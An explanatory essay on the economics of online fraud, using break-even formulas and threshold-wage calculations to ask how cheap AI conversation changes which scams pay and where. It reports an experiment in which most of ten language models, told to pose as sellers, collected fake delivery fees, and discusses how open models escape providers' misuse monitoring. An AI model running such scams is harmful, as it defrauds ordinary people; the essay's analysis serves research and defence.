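# How wage differences between countries shape which AI-enabled frauds pay

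## Low-paid labour in online fraud

Online fraud is the use of the internet or the phone to take money by deception. Some kinds, such as false investments and fake romances, are older than the internet, and others exist only because websites pay for clicks, views and reviews. Nearly all online fraud has relied on people to write the messages, open the accounts, answer the phone and move the money, and these workers often live in countries where wages are a small fraction of the victim's. Researchers who treat fraud as a business therefore study what each job costs, who will do it at that price, and how much money the fraud brings in.

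### One fraud from first contact to cash-out

In a technical support scam, a victim sees an alarming message about a virus, phones the number on the screen and pays for repairs the computer doesn't need. For *Dial One for Scam*, Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2017) built a program that searched the web for such messages for eight months, and then interacted with 60 of the scammers.

In the early version of the scam, from about 2008, callers rang strangers one after another. A few years later the scammers turned to malicious adverts, which send a browser to a page with a fake virus warning, often with an alarm or a recorded voice. First contact then took almost no human time. The program found about 22,000 of these pages, but only some 1,500 phone numbers. The number of scam sites it found each week rose throughout the study, and the number of phone numbers grew more slowly. One likely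 reason is that copying a page costs almost nothing, whereas somebody has to answer each number. The adverts also meant that staff spoke only to people whom the warning had already frightened into ringing.

The labour in technical support scams goes into the phone call. According to *Dial One for Scam*, scammers talked for 17 minutes on average before asking for money, and the average price was $290.9. Most worked in organised call centres, and a typical centre had 11 people on the phones. According to Newswise's summary of the findings, *Top 9 Results From the Largest Study of Technical Support Scams*, most centres were in India, while the victims were mainly in English-speaking countries.

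More recent cases show how many people besides the caller these frauds involve. India's Central Bureau of Investigation broke up a group in Pune whose members posed as US tax and immigration officials and frightened Americans, mostly people who feared legal action, into paying $500 to $3,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *CBI Busts International Cyber Fraud Racket in Pune; 3 Held*. The group bought leads from vendors, who also supplied the toll-free numbers, and recruited staff from across India to work in rented flats for cash, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *CBI Busts ₹4-Crore/Month Cyber Fraud Racket Targeting U.S. Citizens From Pune, Mumbai*.

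Larger operations look much like ordinary sales companies. Leaked files from two investment-scam businesses, which journalists published as the "Scam Empire", show a call centre and a separate back office. Qurium's *The Milking* describes a department within the call centre that only enrols new victims. Finance Magnates reported that one business had about 85 employees in Tbilisi and the other had at least 480 people in several countries. According to Cavaglieri's *Scam Empire*, the two businesses together took at least $275 million from 32,934 people, or roughly $8,300 each.

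The remaining work is the cash-out, which turns a victim's payment into money the fraudster can safely spend. The Pune group asked for gift cards or Bitcoin and moved the proceeds through cryptocurrency, hawala (an informal network of brokers who transfer money on trust) and mule accounts, which are bank accounts whose holders pass on stolen money, sometimes without knowing it. People have to recruit these account holders, and investigators in Pune suspect that bank officials helped to open accounts with forged papers. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) study software that poses as a victim to draw scammers out. Their paper, *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, treats mule accounts as a limited stock in which scammers have to replace each exposed account at a cost.

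Some cash-out work cannot move to a low-wage country. In what the FBI calls gold courier scams, a courier collects cash or precious metal from the victim in person. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records about 725 complaints of this kind and losses of $311.8 million, or around $430,000 a complaint. Because the courier has to be where the victim is, a courier in Ohio presumably expects to earn something close to Ohio wages.

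### Costs, wages and the next best job

The fixed cost of a fraud is the cost of setting it up, which stays the same however many attempts follow. The marginal cost is the cost of one more attempt. In the technical support scam, the warning page is a fixed cost, and showing it to one more person costs almost nothing. The marginal cost of a phone call is the pay for at least 17 minutes of a worker's time, and more when the victim argues.

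Security researchers call a fraud a scalable attack if its cost barely rises with the number of people approached, as with bulk spam, and a targeted attack if it needs effort for each victim, as with a romance scam. Technical support scams combine the two. Scammers use a scalable stage to select the people who will receive the more expensive individual attention.

The location of the expensive part of a fraud depends on the wage differential, the gap in pay for similar work between countries. Lawful businesses use this gap too, such as an airline that answers its phones in Manila instead of Chicago. *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), a handbook from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), lists average monthly wages in US dollars, based on data from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The table uses figures for 2023, the latest year with a figure for the Philippines.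 The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a 160-hour month.

| Country | Average monthly wage, 2023 | US wage as a multiple of it | Cost of a 17-minute call |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $5,334 | 1 | $9.45 |
| United Kingdom | $3,150 | 1.7 | $5.58 |
| Brazil | $573 | 9.3 | $1.01 |
| Thailand | $476 | 11.2 | $0.84 |
| Philippines | $316 | 16.9 | $0.56 |

By 2024 the US figure had risen to $5,985 and Thailand's had fallen to $468, widening that gap to nearly 13 times. Even the American call looks cheap compared with a price of $290. But most calls presumably end without a payment, and the scammer has to pay for the time spent on those too, so the difference between $9.45 and 56 cents greatly affects what a fraud earns.

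These averages are only a rough guide to what a fraud worker costs. ILO earnings data cover only people who have an employer, according to Our World in Data's *Average hourly earnings of employees* (2026), and many people in poor countries work for themselves, often for less. Exchange rates matter too. The average Swiss wage in 2024 was $103,465 at market rates, more than 15 times Colombia's, according to the OECD's *Average wage*. That puts the Colombian wage below $6,900, but it comes to $20,293 after adjustment for Colombia's lower prices. The lower Colombian figure reflects what an employer with dollars pays, and the higher one reflects what the worker can buy, so both honest employers and fraudsters can offer a fairly good job at low cost.

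The least a fraud must pay to attract workers depends on their outside option, meaning what they could earn in the best legal work open to them. A waiter who takes home $80 a night will not leave to wash cars for $60. For many people, even the best legal work pays very little. Lennon (2026) reports for UN News that the ILO projects global unemployment of only 4.9% for 2026. But about 300 million people who work earn less than $3 a day, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

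Legal online work has changed what some of these workers could earn outside fraud. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* examines microwork, which consists of small online tasks paid individually. On the platform it studied, the average task paid less than 15 cents, and a task in the United States paid at least three times as much as one in Bangladesh. Workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries could still earn more than their legal minimum wage, because over 90% of tasks take about ten minutes or less. They would need a steady supply of tasks to do so, and most of the workers surveyed spent under ten hours a week on them. Microwork therefore slightly raises what many people could earn legally, but perhaps not enough to compete with a full-time job in a fraudulent call centre.

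Fraud groups do not have to match what workers could earn elsewhere if those workers cannot leave. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

### Three activities that go by one name

People often use "online fraud" for three different activities, and the money comes from a different place in each.

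The callers in Pune defrauded individuals. In this kind of fraud, victims usually pay from their savings, and a single success can bring in hundreds or thousands of dollars.

Deceiving a platform that pays for attention or work brings in far smaller sums at a time. Websites earn advertising money when people view them, and shops rank higher when buyers praise them, so people are paid to pose as viewers and buyers. The World Bank's researchers found microwork tasks that asked for positive product reviews with set keywords, and others that asked workers to click on particular links to push a page up the search results. They note that inflating clicks may count as fraud. These practices harm advertisers, competitors, the platform and shoppers who trust the reviews. Workers can also deceive a platform by pretending to be from another country to collect that country's pay.

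Websites try to keep out software and fake accounts by setting a small puzzle (a CAPTCHA) or texting a code to a phone. Solving the puzzle or supplying the phone number does not take money from victims directly, but other people buy these services to commit fraud. The price therefore depends on how much the buyers expect to make.

Workers cannot always tell whether a task serves a fraud. The World Bank's list of sample microtasks includes captcha solving and liking and sharing posts, alongside data entry and translation. A worker in Dhaka who does an hour of each may not know which of them contributed to a fraud. A fraudster may well buy accounts that got past security checks, fake followers to make them look real, and a caller to talk to whoever responds.

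### What victims report losing

Statistics on losses mostly cover fraud against people and companies. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center sorts complaints into some two dozen crime types, and none of them is for fake clicks or bought followers. For 2025 it recorded 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, 26% more than the year before. Fraud that used the internet or other technology accounted for $17.7 billion of the losses. Investment fraud was the largest type at $8.6 billion, $7.2 billion of it from cryptocurrency scams. Email scams against businesses caused losses of $3.0 billion, and technical support scams $2.1 billion.

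That last figure comes from 47,794 complaints and averages almost $44,700 per complaint, far more than the $290 callers were asking for a decade ago. Part of the difference must arise because people who lose $290 seldom report it to the FBI. But the fraud has probably also changed from selling worthless repairs to emptying accounts, as the courier cases suggest. If so, callers can now profit from spending much longer than 17 minutes on a promising victim.

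Reported losses understate the true total by an unknown amount. US consumers reported $15.9 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission for 2025. Satyam and colleagues note that for 2024, when consumers reported about $12 billion, the Commission thought the full cost might be as high as $195.9 billion. The Consumer Federation of America estimates losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That estimate is more than seven times the FBI's total, but it is based on FBI data, so it is not an independent check on that total. The reported figures are safer for comparing kinds of fraud, although they too will be skewed towards those that take large sums.

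### What language models changed

A large language model is a program that writes text on request, and similar systems produce speech and images. Their price depends on chips, electricity and the seller's pricing, and hardly at all on wages where the buyer lives. An hour of fluent English conversation used to cost many times more in Chicago than in Manila, but from a model it costs about the same in both. Models also weaken the language limit on call centres, which could only defraud people whose language their staff spoke. Scammers already use these tools. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* lists fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos, and Satyam and colleagues describe a move from machine-written messages to systems that run the whole conversation. The FBI tied 22,364 complaints and $893 million to AI in 2025, about 4% of all losses. The true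 share is probably higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. People still work in scam call centres. NDTV's *Fake Call Centre Targeting US Citizens Busted In Gurugram, 11 Arrested* reports that in September 2026 police in Gurugram, near Delhi, arrested 11 people at a call centre that was posing as American customer service.

For two decades, cheap labour has helped determine which frauds were worth running and from where. AI can now do part of that work at nearly the same price everywhere. Which frauds will become profitable as a result, and how much will it still matter where fraudsters live?

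## When a fraud pays

An attempt at fraud breaks even when its expected takings equal its expected cost. For a single attempt, the break-even condition is:

p × S × (1 − k) = t × w + c + e

On the left, p is the chance of success, S is the sum the victim pays, and k is the share of that sum lost in the cash-out, for example to the holders of mule accounts. On the right, t is the time a worker spends on the attempt, w is the hourly wage, c is the cost of tools and accounts, and e is the expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of the penalty. The fraud makes money if the left side is larger.

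A thief can lose the whole sum in the cash-out. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley counts an attack as a failure if the thief gets a bank password but cannot move the money irreversibly. He leaves punishment out of his calculations because he considers the risk of arrest negligible for people who attack over the internet. That is probably about right for someone emailing another continent, but the risk is higher for a call centre, which has an address and a payroll, as the arrests in Pune and Gurugram show. A year in prison also means more lost pay where wages are higher. A 5% chance each year of spending the next year in prison reduces expected earnings by roughly 5%, which is about $30 a year for someone earning 30 cents an hour and $3,000 for someone earning $30 an hour.

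The condition covers one attempt, so it ignores fixed costs. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) includes them in the value of a software attack, which is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. An attack on a program with 10 million users costs more to build than one on a program with 10,000, but far less than 1,000 times more, so criminals mostly leave small programs alone. Fixed costs should also protect people whose language has few speakers, because somebody has to write the script and build the fake website before the first victim pays.

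A fraud that covers its costs may still attract no workers if they can earn more elsewhere. For someone working alone, the takings left after deducting the cash-out, tools and expected punishment have to come to more per hour than their best legal job pays. An employer has to offer a wage high enough to attract workers and low enough to leave a profit, unless guards stop the workers from leaving.

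### One fraud at three wages

Suppose each attempt takes half an hour of a worker's time and succeeds 2% of the time. Cashing out takes 30% of the proceeds, and tools, accounts and the expected cost of punishment add up to 10 cents an attempt. These numbers are invented, and keeping the 10 cents the same at every wage is a simplification. The table shows the expected profit per attempt for four sizes of fraud, including $290, the amount technical support scammers were requesting a decade ago.

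| Sum taken from a victim | Profit at $0.30 an hour | Profit at $3 an hour | Profit at $30 an hour | Highest wage the fraud can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.03 | −$1.32 | −$14.82 | $0.36 |
| $50 | $0.45 | −$0.90 | −$14.40 | $1.20 |
| $290 | $3.81 | $2.46 | −$11.04 | $7.92 |
| $2,000 | $27.75 | $26.40 | $12.90 | $55.80 |

At a wage of 30 cents an hour, the fraud breaks even when a victim pays about $18. The break-even payment is $114 at $3 an hour and $1,079 at $30. The frauds that take $20 or $50 are profitable only at the lowest wage, and the $290 fraud is profitable at $3 but not at $30.

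A fraud must also pay workers at least what they could earn elsewhere. The $50 fraud can pay at most $1.20 an hour, so it would not attract the average employee in the Philippines, who earned about $2 an hour in 2023. It could attract some of the 300 million workers who earn less than $3 a day, which is under 38 cents an hour over an eight-hour day. But the work also requires a phone, a connection and knowledge of the victim's language, and people who have all of these can presumably find better-paid legal work. Small frauds that need conversation may therefore have been rare because hardly anyone who could do the work would accept the wage.

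The result is sensitive to the success rate. If a better story doubled it to 4%, the $50 fraud could support a wage of $2.60, which would be enough to tempt the average Filipino employee.

### Testing the condition on spam

Spam is the simplest case, because t is almost zero. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often it works. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers used to send spam, and changed the links in some of the messages to lead to a copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy could not take payment, so they counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale. Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these altered emails, which brought about 10,500 visits and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12 million emails. The orders would have totaled $2,731.88.

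That works out at about $8 in orders per million messages. The pharmacy probably kept around half, leaving the sender about $4. Kanich and colleagues cite reports that hired spammers charged a little under $80 per million, so anyone who hired them for this campaign would have lost money unless the price had been a twentieth of that. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) quotes a higher price, $100 to $500 per million, from research published in 2011.

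Yet Storm kept sending the emails. Kanich and colleagues conclude that its owners were probably selling the pills themselves. In that case, each extra email cost almost nothing, and the main expense was a fixed cost, which they guess was the pay of two or three good programmers. They watched only about 1.5% of the network, and scaling their figures up to the whole network gives about $3.5 million in orders a year. That estimate is shaky because it rests on 28 sales, and they warn other researchers not to apply their conversion rates elsewhere.

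The break-even condition fits this case well, since spam earns too little per message to pay for human work on each one. If someone earning 30 cents an hour spent ten seconds on each message, a million messages would cost about $830 in wages and bring in $8 of orders.

### Why individual attention rarely paid

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses the spam figures as a benchmark for targeted attacks. Herley assumes the campaign broke even at about $2,800. For the same amount, an attacker who spends one hour on each person, with that time valued at the US minimum wage, can reach 386 people.

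To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker has to make up for reaching fewer people with a higher success rate, larger sums, or both. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people and the targeted attacker takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, the targeted attacker's success rate still has to be ten times as high. In one experiment that Herley cites, personalising a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords) raised the share of people who fell for it from 16% to 72%. That is 4.5 times as high, but a spammer can reach 100,000 times as many people.

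Stealing larger sums is the better way to make an unprofitable fraud pay, but it works only if a few people have far more to steal than everyone else and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. An attacker who needs victims with above-average wealth should therefore ignore nearly everybody, and Herley thinks this is why so many careless people come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using a pet's name to get into a bank account, which might occasionally work. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts were worth.

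Competition further reduces the targeted attacker's profit. When anyone can collect passwords in bulk, thieves end up with more passwords than they have mule accounts to move the money through, so each password is worth less. A spammer can respond by sending more messages, but a targeted attacker still spends an hour on each victim and earns less for it.

This argument depends on the wage. With orders of about $100, matching the spam campaign takes 28 sales, or $2,800. At the US minimum wage, that sum covers an hour on each of 386 people, so an attacker must succeed with 7% of them. At 30 cents an hour, it covers about 9,300 people, and the attacker needs to succeed with only 0.3%. Targeted frauds that Herley's figures rule out can therefore pay where wages are low, which may partly explain why romance scams became an industry.

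### Why an unlikely story can pay

Scammers who email offers of a share in a stolen fortune, like technical support scammers, spend time only on people who respond. Most of their emails mention West Africa, although the scammers could easily claim to be writing from somewhere else, such as Switzerland. In the collection that Herley checked, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country.

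His explanation is that the story screens people. If pursuing one person costs C, each person who pays brings a net gain of G, and a share d of people would pay, then pursuing everyone makes money only if d is greater than C ÷ (G + C). This is the earlier break-even condition, with d as the chance of success and C replacing its entire right-hand side. If one person in a hundred would pay, a success has to gain 99 times what an attempt costs. In the $290 example above, a worker on 30 cents an hour breaks even if one person in 800 pays, compared with one in 127 at $3 an hour and one in 13 at $30.

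Fraudsters lose money on people who write back for weeks before realising it is a fraud. Suppose that an absurd email draws 100 replies and 10 of those people eventually pay $500 each, while a believable one draws 2,000 replies and 20 payers. Following up each reply takes five hours on average. At $3 an hour, the absurd email makes $3,500 and the believable one loses $20,000, despite having twice as many victims. The absurd email saves 9,500 hours of work, mostly by putting off people who would never have paid.

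Pursuing the wrong people also hurts a scammer more when victims are rare. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can tell a good prospect from a hopeless one nine times out of ten, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. If a tenth of the population would pay, the scammer does best to go after 82% of those people. If only a hundredth would, the scammer does best to go after 34% of them, because the rest are too hard to distinguish from people who wouldn't pay. There are ten times fewer potential victims in the second case, but 24 times fewer actual victims. When potential victims are rarer still, a tenfold drop in their number can cut the number of actual victims a thousandfold.

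A scammer with little money may also run out before finding a victim. If each attempt costs $20 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is a 37% chance that the first thousand attempts, which cost $20,000, will all fail. The scammer then can't tell whether the fraud is unprofitable or they have just been unlucky.

Herley relies on a model and the text of the emails, not on scammers' accounts, and some senders may simply copy stories that others use. The model predicts that opening emails will become more plausible as conversation gets cheaper. In the example of the two emails, the believable one becomes the better choice once following up a reply costs less than about $2.60, or 53 cents an hour.

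### When conversation costs almost nothing

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that the work of persuading each person to send money, not the number of replies, had always limited scams. They argued that a chatbot that does this work lets scammers pursue people who would never believe a story about a Nigerian fortune.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, has since measured what that work costs. She told ten language models to pose as someone giving away garden furniture and to collect a delivery fee of $70, or $35 in advance if the buyer hesitated. In this scam, which is common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, the furniture never arrives. Each model also played the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total to run, or 1.5 cents each, and 737 of them ended in a payment.

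The 61% success rate is a poor guide to real fraud, because all the simulated buyers wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery. Even then, only 21% of the most suspicious buyers paid when the model complied, and one model, Grok, refused the task every time. The cost is more informative. A real scammer might ask for $35, lose 30% of it in the cash-out, and spend 10 cents per conversation on accounts and other expenses that Squire did not count. With a model, the scam would then break even if one person in 213 paid. If a person did the talking and took ten minutes, one in 163 would have to pay at a wage of 30 cents an hour, one in 41 at $3, and one in 5 at $30.

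Using the model costs only slightly less than hiring the cheapest worker, because accounts and other expenses already make up most of the cost. The saving over a worker paid $3 is large, and at a wage of $30 the scam was hardly viable before. As wages become a smaller part of the cost, hiring where labour is cheapest gives less of an advantage, and accounts, cash-out and punishment matter more to whether the fraud is profitable.

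Cheap AI conversation weakens both of Herley's arguments. The $2,800 that paid for 386 hours at the minimum wage would buy about 187,000 AI conversations of the length Squire tested, and a success rate of 0.015%, or 28 sales, would match the spam campaign. A targeted attack no longer needs rich victims, so people with ordinary savings lose some of the protection they had when they weren't worth an hour of a scammer's time. Romance scams take weeks, so each conversation will cost more than 1.5 cents. But even at 50 cents a reply, the believable email in the two-email example makes $9,000 and the absurd one $4,950. At that price, a thousand failures in a row cost $500 instead of $20,000, so a beginner can afford to learn by trial and error.

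Some of the gain may not last, because the argument about competition still holds. If anyone can run thousands of conversations, many people will, potential victims will grow warier, and demand for mule accounts will rise. Defenders can use the same tools. Herley suggested flooding scammers with plausible people who never pay, which lowers the share of real prospects, and the decoys that Satyam and colleagues study do this. In their model, a scammer puts in more effort only as the victim seems more real. But a scammer loses very little money when a decoy wastes a program's time, so decoys will probably do the most harm when a human takes over or the scammer has to reveal a mule account.

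### Are richer victims worth more?

The sum S also varies between countries, and one might expect it to rise with income. The best evidence comes from markets where criminals sell access to other people's accounts, because buyers there pay according to what they hope to make.

In *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020), Campobasso and Allodi collected data on about 262,000 stolen profiles from a Russian market. A profile contains a victim's passwords and enough detail about their browser for a thief to pass as them. Half cost $5 or less, and the most expensive cost $96. Prices rose with the GDP per person of the victim's country, with a correlation of 0.4. In a smaller sample, a 10% higher GDP per person went with a price about 22 cents higher. Controlling for the types of account in each profile reduced the difference to 4 cents. People in rich countries are more likely to have payment and shopping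 accounts, and buyers seem to pay mainly for those.

Nurmi and colleagues studied Genesis Market, which sold similar access at a median price of $5. They fitted a separate line for each country relating price to the number of compromised services, and found no effect of country when they compared the lines. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the other study found almost no effect of national wealth after allowing for the accounts in a profile, and Nurmi and colleagues found none after allowing for the number of accounts. A profile from a rich country is worth more on average, but a Brazilian's profile with a well-stocked payment account is worth about as much as a similar one from Britain.

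Prices for access to accounts and machines differ much less between countries than wages do. Campobasso and Allodi estimate that a profile from a country ten times richer sells for about $5 more, or only about $1 more when the accounts are the same. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT course notes, gives an older, rougher figure with a wider gap, about 10 cents for an infected computer in the United States and 1 cent in Asia. Because these are prices for access, they may understate what a richer victim is worth to a scammer who persuades people to hand over their savings.

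A fraud that could take more money from each victim can also be less likely to succeed. The United States received far more of Storm's spam than any other country and had the lowest response rate, while India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest. Kanich and colleagues attributed this mostly to better spam filters and more experienced users, not to differences in what people wanted to buy.

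## When a machine is cheaper than a low-paid worker

A fraudster saves money by automating a job only if the machine does it for less than the worker's pay. The hourly wage at which the two cost the same is the threshold wage:

threshold wage = machine's cost per usable result ÷ hours a person needs for one

Suppose a model can do a task for 5 cents that takes a person ten minutes. A person can do six of these tasks an hour, so the worker and the model cost the same at a wage of $0.30 an hour, or $2.40 for an eight-hour day. Anyone who pays workers more than that would save money by switching to the model. The average Filipino wage of about $2 an hour is nearly seven times this threshold.

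### What the simple calculation leaves out

Models often fail. If only half of the attempts are usable, each usable result costs 10 cents and the threshold doubles to $0.60. People make mistakes too. A worker who fails one task in four needs over 13 minutes for each usable result, which lowers the threshold to $0.45.

Somebody also has to catch the model's failures. Suppose the worker makes no mistakes, and a person on the same wage spends two minutes checking each of the model's attempts. If half the attempts are usable, each usable result takes four minutes of checking. The model then saves six minutes of work instead of ten, and the threshold rises to $1.00. If only one attempt in five is usable, each usable result takes ten minutes of checking, as long as doing the task by hand, and the model saves nothing at any wage.

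The fixed cost of setting up the system also raises the threshold. If setup costs $500 more than recruiting and training people, the threshold is $6.00 for a fraud that needs only 1,000 usable results, $1.50 for 10,000 and $1.05 for 100,000. Small operations in low-wage countries therefore have the least reason to automate.

Finally, a machine and a person may not do the job equally well. Take the fraud from the last section, which takes $50 from a victim and leaves $35 after the cash-out. Suppose each attempt now needs ten minutes of conversation, which costs 5 cents with a worker on 30 cents an hour and 10 cents with a model. If the model succeeds with 2.2% of people and the worker with 2%, the model's extra successes are worth 7 cents an attempt, so it makes 2 cents more per attempt than the worker. At those success rates, the model is more profitable than any worker who earns more than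 18 cents an hour.

The success rate matters more when a fraud takes a larger sum. If it takes $2,000, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is worth $2.80 an attempt. A 10-cent model that succeeds with 1.8% of people would be less profitable than any worker who earns less than $17.40 an hour, and making the model free would lower that figure only to $16.80. Fraudsters who take large sums therefore have good reason to keep their most persuasive callers, even if a less persuasive model is good enough for small sums.

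### An early model of the costs

The fullest early version of this comparison is Musser (2023), *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. It examines when a language model would save money for someone who runs fake accounts to spread political messages. Propaganda has a different aim from fraud, but the work is similar because both need large amounts of short text. Most of the paper's figures on wages and output come from press reports about Russian operations.

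| Variable | Meaning | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person checks a post than writes one | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of generating one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of generated posts that are usable | Varied freely |
| λ | Chance that the model's provider detects the misuse, per post | Varied freely |
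| P | Cost of each detection to the operator | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
| FC | Fixed cost of obtaining or adapting a model | Depends on the scenario |

A post written by hand costs about 44 cents on average with these figures, and a generated one costs about a cent. If nobody checks the posts, the threshold wage is L × IC, which is at most 60 cents an hour, so the machine is cheaper at every wage in the table. But Musser expected most operators to have a person approve each post. That arrangement beats writing by hand when

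(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

Solving for the wage shows that the machine is cheaper when a worker earns more than L × IC ÷ (p − 1/α) an hour. This adds unusable posts and checking time to the earlier calculation. A person needs 1/L hours to write a post and 1/(αL) hours to check one. Here p is the share of the model's posts that are usable, not a victim's chance of paying. With the other variables at the middle of their ranges, the threshold is $1.80 an hour if a quarter of the posts are usable and 26 cents if three-quarters are.

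Musser's main result is that a model starts to save money once about 25% of its posts are usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. The threshold is low because rejecting a bad post is quick. Someone who checks posts six times as fast as they write them can check six in the time it takes to write one, so the model saves money if, on average, slightly more than one of the six is usable.

Nearly all the uncertainty in that result comes from the speed of checking, and hardly any from wages. But the result only covers wages down to $1.41 an hour, and below that wages start to matter. With everything else at its middle value, the usable share has to reach 19% at a wage of $5.47 an hour, 27% at $1.41 and 67% at 30 cents. So in 2023 a model had to be much more reliable to displace the lowest-paid workers.

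If three-quarters of a model's posts were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts, although the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser also asked whether a company that sells access to a model could deter misuse by monitoring for it. To deter an operator whose only alternative was writing by hand, the company would need to catch about 4% of posts, and each detection would have to take up some of the operator's time. Monitoring is a much weaker deterrent when operators can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run unobserved. If 70% of an open model's posts were usable, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the campaign.

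Fixed costs are a much smaller obstacle for an operation that adapts an open model than for one that trains its own. In one of Musser's scenarios, the $600 cost of adapting an open model is recovered after about 130,000 posts. Recovering the $4.6 million cost of training a new model would take about 410 million posts, so it would be worthwhile for almost no propagandist, let alone a fraud ring.

Since 2023 the usable share has risen and the price has fallen. A price of a tenth of a cent per post lowers the usable share needed to undercut a worker on 30 cents an hour from 67% to 22%. Open models have also improved. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the best ones that run on a home computer's graphics card a year or less behind the strongest models. Pictures have become more convincing too. According to Epoch AI's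 *Our latest work*, American adults recognised images from early versions of one generator as AI-made about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The biggest change is probably that human checking has become optional for some tasks. Musser thought full automation was unlikely for most campaigns, but the models in Squire's furniture experiment held entire conversations without anyone approving the messages.

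People do not always switch to a machine when it is cheaper. Musser points out that faked video stayed a minor part of Russian propaganda for years after the technology existed, and suggests that ease of use may affect adoption more than capability does. The accounts that post the messages may also cost more than the messages.

### How fast the threshold is falling

If only the machine's price changes, the threshold wage falls at the same rate as that price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents a question in under 18 months.

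At that rate, wage differences between countries would protect workers only briefly. The average American wage is 17 times the average Philippine wage. If a machine's cost fell 13-fold a year, it would undercut an average Filipino about 13 months after it became cheaper than an average American. About eight months later, it would cost the same as someone earning $3 a day, or 38 cents an hour.

Other measures show a slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted list prices per token (a word or part of one) for the capability of the models on sale. The adjusted price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and all of that fall came in 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), with a different adjustment, found a fall of about 70% a year. But the average price buyers paid fell only 17% a year. The table applies each rate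 to a task with a threshold wage of $3 an hour today.

| Measure | Fall per year | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | $0.23 | $0.02 |
| Adjusted list price (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 70% | $0.90 | $0.27 |
| Adjusted list price (Zhu) | 40% | $1.80 | $1.08 |
| Average price paid (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 17% | $2.49 | $2.07 |

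These figures measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to get an answer of a fixed quality, including all the text a model generates on the way. The other measures cover the price of text across the market. Epoch's measure is closer to what a fraudster would pay for messages that only need to be good enough, provided the cheapest model will write them. It may not, since one of the ten models in Squire's experiment refused every time. Zhu also looked at the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, but had data on too few of the models in Epoch's study to test Epoch's result.

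A particular job in a fraud may not get 13 times cheaper each year, because the rate varies by task. Roodman and Bye report a 7- to 10-fold annual fall in cost for games and a 16- to 19-fold fall for maths. Even within maths, *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of problems and 3.2-fold on another. In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the level of performance.

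Prices also fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have been able to write plausible short messages for years, so the price of scam text is probably falling at a rate closer to the slower one. The price of newer skills, such as operating a website without help, may be falling much faster.

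Benchmarks can overstate how capable cheap models are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that part of the measured fall in cost may come from small models trained to imitate larger ones, which do unusually well on tests but seem more brittle overall. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Persuading a stranger to pay a delivery fee is presumably easier than research, but a fraud that runs for weeks gives a brittle model many chances to make a mistake.

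Lastly, a cheaper model doesn't reduce the other costs. In the earlier example with 10,000 usable results, the threshold was $1.50, of which $0.50 came from the $500 set-up cost. A 13-fold fall in the model's price would lower the threshold to $0.58, rather than the $0.12 it would reach if the set-up cost fell as much. A second 13-fold fall would lower it only to $0.51. In the example built on Squire's conversations, a 13-fold fall in the model's price would reduce the cost of an attempt only from 11.5 cents to 10.1.

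### Replacing workers, speeding them up and making new frauds pay

The threshold wage describes only what happens when a machine replaces a worker and the fraud carries on with fewer people.

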